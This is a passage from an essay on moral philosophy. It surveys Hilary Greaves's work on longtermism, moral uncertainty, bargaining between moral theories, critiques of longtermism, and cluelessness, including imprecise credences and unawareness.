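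Actual populations may be large enough. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last a million years with 7 billion people per century, and the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The net gain on totalism is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so lowering the risk has the higher expected moral value if your credence in totalism is more than about 1% of your credence in the person-affecting view. The ratio for settling space, under different assumptions, is a hundred million to one.

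All this depends on how we compare units of value between theories. In the doubling example, multiplying every value on averagism by a million raises the threshold from 12 people to 12 million. For any fixed exchange rate, a large enough population still exceeds the threshold, but the rate determines whether the actual population is large enough. Totalism and a person-affecting view can share a natural unit, a given benefit to someone who already exists. If we instead scale theories so that each has equal influence, Greaves and Ord find that their result is no longer guaranteed.

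The same problem affects uncertainty about discounting. Suppose you have 10% credence in a zero rate and 90% in a rate of 1%. Martin Weitzman's method averages the weights that each rate gives to a benefit 500 years away, which gives 0.11, about 16 times the weight at 1%. For benefits further in the future, the lowest rate dominates. Christian Gollier pointed out that the highest rate dominates if we compare values at the later date instead. In this example, that gives a weight under 0.008. Greaves reports both results in her survey and argues that neither method follows from expected utility theory in general.

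Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored an alternative in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They model the decision as a negotiation between parts of a person, each committed to a different moral theory. The "disagreement point" is what happens if the talks fail. An option's gain on a theory is its value on that theory minus the value of the disagreement point on that theory. Raising each gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory, then multiplying the results, gives the option's Nash product. The best bargain is the option with the largest Nash product. Multiplying all the values on one theory by a million multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and we need no exchange rate between theories.

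Here is a simple case. You must divide a budget between two projects. One has value only on totalism, in which you have a credence of 1%, and the other has value only on averagism. If the talks fail, you spend nothing. With a share x going to the totalist project, the product is proportional to

x^0.01 × (1 − x)^0.99,

which is largest when x = 0.01. The totalist project gets 1% of the money, however much is at stake on totalism. Maximising expected moral value would give it the whole budget if the stakes were high enough.

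This is why bargaining seems less prone to domination by one high-stakes theory. But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the averagist project got everything when bargaining failed, the averagist side would have nothing to gain from a deal and the totalist project would get nothing. The result can also change if the parties bargain over many decisions together, because each can then give way on what matters less to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the expected-value approach is better. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see the dominance of totalism as a reason to reject that approach.

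### From better to obligatory

To get from which outcomes are better to what we ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill use a "stakes-sensitivity" argument for deontic strong longtermism:

1. When a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
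3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option close to the best.

A side-constraint forbids certain acts, such as torture, even when they would do more good. A prerogative permits you to give special weight to your own life and the people close to you. If we add axiological strong longtermism, the view that the options close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future, then deontic strong longtermism follows.

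Greaves and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a child who asks you to wade into a shallow pond for her football. You may refuse, even though her joy might outweigh the damage to your clothes, but you may not refuse to wade in if she is drowning. A few philosophers would object that one outcome cannot be better overall than another. Greaves has recently been working on this issue, asking how far every plausible moral theory must include something very close to an axiology.

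The second premise is most secure when people have already decided how much to give and are choosing where to give it. It is less secure when they are deciding how much to give, because they could then be required to give most of their income to benefit the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to what morality can require, few people in rich countries are anywhere near it. They claim that the stakes are high enough "at least" on their main and low estimates of the number of future lives, so it is unclear whether the stakes are high enough on their restricted estimate.

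Non-aggregationists reject the way the argument adds up small benefits. They hold that no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death, so we should compare individual claims, not totals. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran argues that future people have only extremely weak claims to help from longtermist spending, whether we judge by each person's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety improves any one future person's chances by one in 100,000, while a child at risk of malaria stands to gain far more from a bednet.

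Greaves and MacAskill respond that this reasoning has implausible implications in other cases. A Briton who fought in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects, yet may well have been obliged to fight. They make similar points about voting, protesting and cutting carbon emissions. In a footnote, they concede that none of these cases involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, as choosing AI safety over global health might.

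Another difference is that if enough Britons fought, they could together spare each of their compatriots a large risk of a terrible fate. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, even a completely successful effort would improve each future person's chances by only 0.1 percentage points. A non-aggregationist could therefore accept a duty to fight, as a duty to do one's share, but reject a duty to fund AI safety. This distinction is harder to maintain if the risk is 5% or more.

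The second objection is that the good of future people cannot outweigh other moral considerations when our choice also determines who those people will be. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of the damage will fall on people who do not exist yet, and any serious climate policy will change who comes into existence. If the objection worked, the welfare of those people would give governments no obligation to act, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly false. This reply is stronger than the wartime one because climate policy, like the choices longtermists recommend, affects who will exist.

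### Present people, atrocities and guesswork

Longtermism's public critics worry more about what people might do in its name than about axiology. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that it draws attention away from existing suffering and from the political and economic arrangements that cause it. The 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper was easy for such critics to attack because it suggested that when evaluating actions we can often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first 100, or even 1,000, years. The 2021 version drops that wording and adds that the available near-future benefits are small only compared with what we could do for the far future, not in any absolute sense, but that comparison still counts against a malaria charity competing for the same donation.

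Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made the more serious charge in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that people who believe an astronomically valuable future is at stake could use that belief to justify almost anything, including violence. Greaves and MacAskill consider a version of this objection, asking whether the guillotine was justified if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They answer that it was not. They argue that constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

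The first premise of their argument for obligation has the same limit, because it applies only when no serious side-constraints do. So deontic strong longtermism doesn't permit atrocities. The axiological thesis contains no side-constraints, however, and a pure consequentialist who accepts it can give only the second reply, which depends on a better alternative being available. Neither reply addresses the worry that a political leader might cite the far future while ignoring the constraints.

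Other critics have criticized the calculations, because putting a guess about AI beside an estimate for bednets based on trials and field data can make the two look equally reliable. Greaves and MacAskill partly concede this, listing the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case, along with fanaticism and cluelessness.

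## Cluelessness: whether we can know which actions do more good

The expected value of an action depends on what it might cause, and most of what any action causes lies in the far future. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about these distant effects. If so, consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong, cannot guide anyone. Greaves's *Cluelessness* argues that the cases Lenman and others usually discuss are harmless, but that a different kind of ignorance may be a problem for people trying to do good. It also affects non-consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences.

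### Helping someone across the road

Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. As in Greaves's later example of the accidental dictator, this affects which children other people conceive, since a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. The effects of your choice then include every difference between what such a child does and what the other possible child would have done. Those differences almost certainly matter more than helping one person cross a road.

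The number of people who owe their existence to your choice grows with each generation, so its remote effects don't die away like ripples on a pond, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought such effects would. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which you step right each time a fair coin lands heads and left each time it lands tails. Many steps offset each other, but your expected distance from the start still grows as the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. If remote effects add up in the same way, their total is very unlikely to be smaller than the benefit to the old lady. Greaves accepts the consequence that, for any two actions, nobody can be much more than 50% confident that a particular one will actually turn out better.

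The effects do cancel in expected value, however. You can imagine a chain of events by which helping the lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but you can imagine an equally plausible chain by which walking on does. If your credence in each story is p and the dictator does D units of harm, the remote effects contribute

p × (−D) + p × D = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. Only the foreseeable benefit remains, so you should help her.

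This reasoning needs some version of the Principle of Indifference, on which you should give incompatible possibilities equal credence if you have no more reason to believe any one of them than another. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can contradict itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, and you have no evidence for either, so your credence in red should be 1/2. But if you instead list ten possible colours, including red, it should be 1/10. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities.

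Even if the principle applies only to natural partitions, a continuous quantity can have several. If the side of a square is somewhere between 0 and 2 metres, spreading your credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is under 1 metre, but spreading it evenly over the possible areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, gives 1/4.

Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle of indifference is false and that nobody yet knows how to restrict it correctly, at least for many important cases. But she thinks we need some version of it. Statisticians who use a medical trial to revise credences about a drug usually start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before any data come in. A patient who refused to reason like this would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. This example is weaker than it looks, because a large enough trial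 brings most starting credences together anyway. The road case is more convincing. If someone is 90% confident that helping the lady, rather than walking on, would produce the dictator, and admits she has no reason to think so, she is surely making a mistake. It is hard to say what the mistake is without some principle of indifference.

### Bednets and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the road case simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when three conditions hold for a pair of actions, A and B:

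1. we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of A tend to be substantially better than those of B;
2. we have other reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of B tend to be substantially better than those of A;
3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevented among children under five, and by that measure it ranked above most other charities. Saving a child also changes the size of the population. The child will live for perhaps another 60 years and may well have children. But parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive, so the population might end up smaller. Even if we knew whether it would grow or shrink, we would still face serious arguments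 both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

These effects could easily outweigh the life saved. Suppose, for illustration, that saving one child changes the number of people in each later generation by a hundredth of a person on average. Over 5,000 generations, that adds or removes 50 lives. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, citizens put less pressure on their own governments to provide them.

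The Principle of Indifference does not help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated are not mirror images of the arguments that it is underpopulated. By contrast, the story in which helping the old lady produces a dictator has an exact counterpart in which walking past her produces one. No plausible principle requires a credence of 50% whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

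Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than Greaves believes. The line is hard to draw in practice. Helping someone across a road might encourage onlookers to be kind, or it might make impatient drivers take more risks. Walking past has no exact counterpart to either possibility. A case may look simple only because nobody has thought about it for long enough. Greaves could reply that these influences are too slight to matter compared with the help itself, but they might grow if the future is long enough.

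### Imprecise credences

A sceptic would say that complex cluelessness needs no special treatment, and that you should settle on some credence, calculate the expected values and choose the action with the higher one. Other people might settle on different credences, but on this view that gives you no reason to feel troubled. Greaves allows that this may be right. She explores the alternative that, when the evidence doesn't favour one probability function over several others, a rational person keeps them all and so has imprecise credences, which philosophers represent with a set of probability functions.

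Suppose a donation does 1 unit of direct good and also increases the population. The increase does 10 units of good if a larger population is a good thing and 10 units of harm if it is a bad thing. Keeping the money is worth 0. Your set contains two functions, one with a probability of 0.6 that a larger population is good and the other with a probability of 0.4. At 0.6, donating has an expected value of

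1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 3,

and at 0.4 it has an expected value of

1 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.

The two functions therefore disagree about whether you should donate. Greaves compares three rules for such cases.

- **Liberal:** an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function. You may donate or keep the money.
- **Restrictive:** an option is permissible only if no other option has a higher expected value on any function. Neither donating nor keeping the money is permissible.
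- **Supervaluational:** an option is definitely permissible if it is best on every function and definitely impermissible if it is best on none. Otherwise there is no determinate answer. Here there is no determinate answer for either option.

She tests the rules by asking which of them explains the discomfort people feel in these situations. Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options, but most of us would just pick one. The liberal rule does little to explain the discomfort, because it makes your situation much like the ass's: both options have the same status, and you can choose arbitrarily. The restrictive rule has the same drawback, since it also gives both options the same status by forbidding them. It makes your situation a moral dilemma, but not the familiar kind, in which every option involves something terrible, such as killing.

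To Greaves, the supervaluational rule seems the most promising. In the example, exactly one option is permissible on each function, so the two options definitely differ in status. You want to choose the permissible one, but it is indeterminate which one that is. This seems closer to what a worried donor feels, though it doesn't help the donor decide.

Greaves ends the paper by doubting her own diagnosis. The three conditions also hold when a government considers going to war or raising taxes, and when someone chooses a degree course, decides whether to have children or considers giving up caffeine. People who froze at every such decision would seem to have something wrong with them. So either the donor's discomfort is also excessive, or the three conditions don't explain it. The cases differ in at least one way. Someone who takes the wrong job will find out and can leave, whereas a donor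 will never learn how her bednets affected the population of the 25th century. But the three conditions don't cover whether people learn the results of their choices, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

### What a donor can do

In a 2020 talk, *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, Greaves recalled that she used to give only £10 or £20 a month to charity because she doubted that aid worked. Then one of her students told her about GiveWell, which studies the evidence on charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones. She became confident enough to consider giving 10% of her salary.

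Greaves was still following GiveWell's recommendations in 2018, when she discussed cluelessness with Wiblin and Harris. She said that this makes sense only if you judge that most of a charity's important long-run effects come about through the lives it saves, and that these effects are good on balance. Someone who thinks that saving lives is harmful overall, because the world is overpopulated, shouldn't follow the rankings. Greaves had also lost confidence in comparisons between causes. She used to think she could compare a malaria charity with an animal charity by deciding how much a human life was worth relative to a year of a cow's suffering. She no longer thought so, because the number of lives saved is at best a proxy for everything else that follows.

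In the talk she discussed five responses. The most obvious is to make the estimates more thorough, which GiveWell had done. Its 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation counted little except deaths among young children. By 2020 it also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, loss of immunity and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves welcomed this but thought it reduced our ignorance only slightly, because the analysis still left out effects on population in later generations.

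Another response is to estimate all of an action's effects, to the end of time, but Greaves was deeply uncomfortable with this. If she had to guess whether a larger population would be good, she would know that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. One donor might then spend a fifth of her salary on increasing the population while another spent a fifth of his on reducing it, when they could have agreed on a third project. A donor could instead ignore whatever she cannot estimate, which Greaves compared to looking only under the lamppost because it is dark everywhere else. She found this tempting but wrong. She also understood why people might give up on effective altruism, and hoped that they were mistaken.

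She tentatively favoured the response "go longtermist". On this view, if the far-future effects of bednets matter most and we cannot tell whether they are good, we should look for actions whose far-future effects we understand better. She suggested reducing the risk of extinction or improving political institutions that will last for a very long time.

This is a good reason to look for such actions, but it doesn't show that there are any. Greaves began the talk with PlayPumps, roundabouts that were supposed to pump water for African villages as children played on them. They turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People learned this by seeing how the pumps performed, but nobody can observe a project's effects a thousand years from now. In an interview published the same month, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Greaves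 took the more cautious position that cluelessness should make people less sure of longtermism, but also less sure of the view that we should concentrate on the near future. This seems easier to defend, because our ignorance about bednets weakens the case for bednets without adding anything to the case for AI safety.

### Unawareness, arbitrary numbers and ambiguity

Longtermists therefore have to show that they aren't clueless about their own projects. Greaves and MacAskill say that simple cluelessness doesn't threaten longtermism. People fund AI safety research to make AI safer, they argue, and it would be too pessimistic to think that the research is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. They then discuss several other objections.

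One source of cluelessness is considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably not have known that science could transform human life, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. We know that we may be making mistakes just as large, which Greaves and MacAskill call "conscious unawareness". They argue that expected value theory can accommodate it. In their view, a rational choice depends only on the information we have, even though our models leave out detail. We can also include a catch-all possibility for everything we haven't thought of, and the options we know about are no worse because better ones may exist.

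Critics may also object that the numbers are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill answer by working out how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer bednets to AI safety. Suppose there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of itself. The spending then lowers the risk by

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰,

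so each $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹⁷ and saves 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth of what bednets save. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the issue is contentious. Their restricted estimate of 100 lives per $100 uses the same number of future people, but a risk 100 times higher and a reduction 1,000 times larger.

Greaves and MacAskill give much the same answer about imprecise credences. They take no position on whether rational people can or must have them, but doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions would include even one on which AI safety spending saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit this is less clear than their claim about a single precise credence.

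In this calculation, the spending always does at least a little good. Under complex cluelessness, it might do harm. Safety research might make AI systems more useful and so bring forward more dangerous ones. If a probability function gives this harm the same probability as an equally large benefit, the expected value is zero, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴. Tarsney's model has the same limitation because it assumes that we have steered the world into a better state. Greaves and MacAskill are probably right that a sensible precise credence favours success. But to answer someone with imprecise credences, they need the stronger claim that success is more likely on *every* function in any reasonable set.

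The last objection they consider rests on ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single credence can justify this, since red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the second urn. A donor with this preference might choose bednets, because the evidence for them is firmer.

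Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though some philosophers defend it. They add that an altruist who has it should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in the difference she makes. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. If someone offers you a further $100 bet on black, placing it on the same draw removes all the ambiguity, because you will then win $100 whatever happens, even though that bet is ambiguous on its own. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more ambiguous.

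### Maximal cluelessness

Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of Greaves's at the Global Priorities Institute, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He used the maximality rule, which is the same as Greaves's liberal rule. If indirect effects are far larger than direct ones and the evidence about them permits a wide range of credences, few options will beat another on every probability function. We may be unable to rank even the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Studies of how saving lives affects birth rates use different methods and reach different results, so they don't settle the question.

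Mogensen applied his argument to longtermist projects too. He argued that we have no good evidence that raising awareness of the dangers of AI or synthetic biology achieves its ultimate aim, and that people's hunches have a poor record where anyone could check them. He concluded that we have no compelling decision theory that fits a longtermist outlook, takes our uncertainty seriously and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

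One possible answer is that economists don't trust all the methods in those studies equally, so the reasonable range of credences may be narrower than it first appears. Another is that donors could save their money until better evidence arrives, although whoever controls the money later may use it badly.

A more radical answer is to reject imprecise credences. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be precise. Someone might offer you two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value on some function in your set, so the liberal rule permits you to turn down both. This is awkward for the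 liberal rule, though one could avoid the problem by judging the two choices together as a single plan. Requiring precise credences also doesn't give a donor a well-founded number.

Recent work has returned to unawareness. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we should not use ordinary expected value when we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. He proposes an "unawareness-inclusive" version, and argues that our intuitive comparisons do not account for unknown factors precisely enough for us to rank one strategy above another. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he restates the argument and invites critiques. He maintains that we understand the possible consequences of any two actions too coarsely for an impartial altruist to be justified in preferring either, even as a best guess.

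Many philosophers would accept that we cannot give such actions precise expected values. The claim that we shouldn't even form a best guess is much more controversial, because a weak reason in favour of one action still seems to be a reason. DiGiovanni's claim also covers every pair of actions, though we surely know more about some pairs than others. We may know very little about how bednets affect the 25th century, but somewhat more about whether tracking asteroids makes an impact less likely.

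Another reply relies on Greaves and MacAskill's catch-all possibility. If we have no idea what we are overlooking, it seems as likely to favour one action as the other, so it should cancel out just as the dictators did. But Greaves justified cancellation in the road case on the grounds that every story about helping has an equally plausible counterpart about walking on. Nobody can check whether this is true of possibilities no one has thought of. AI safety research and bednet distribution are also so different that there is little reason to expect their unknown effects to match.
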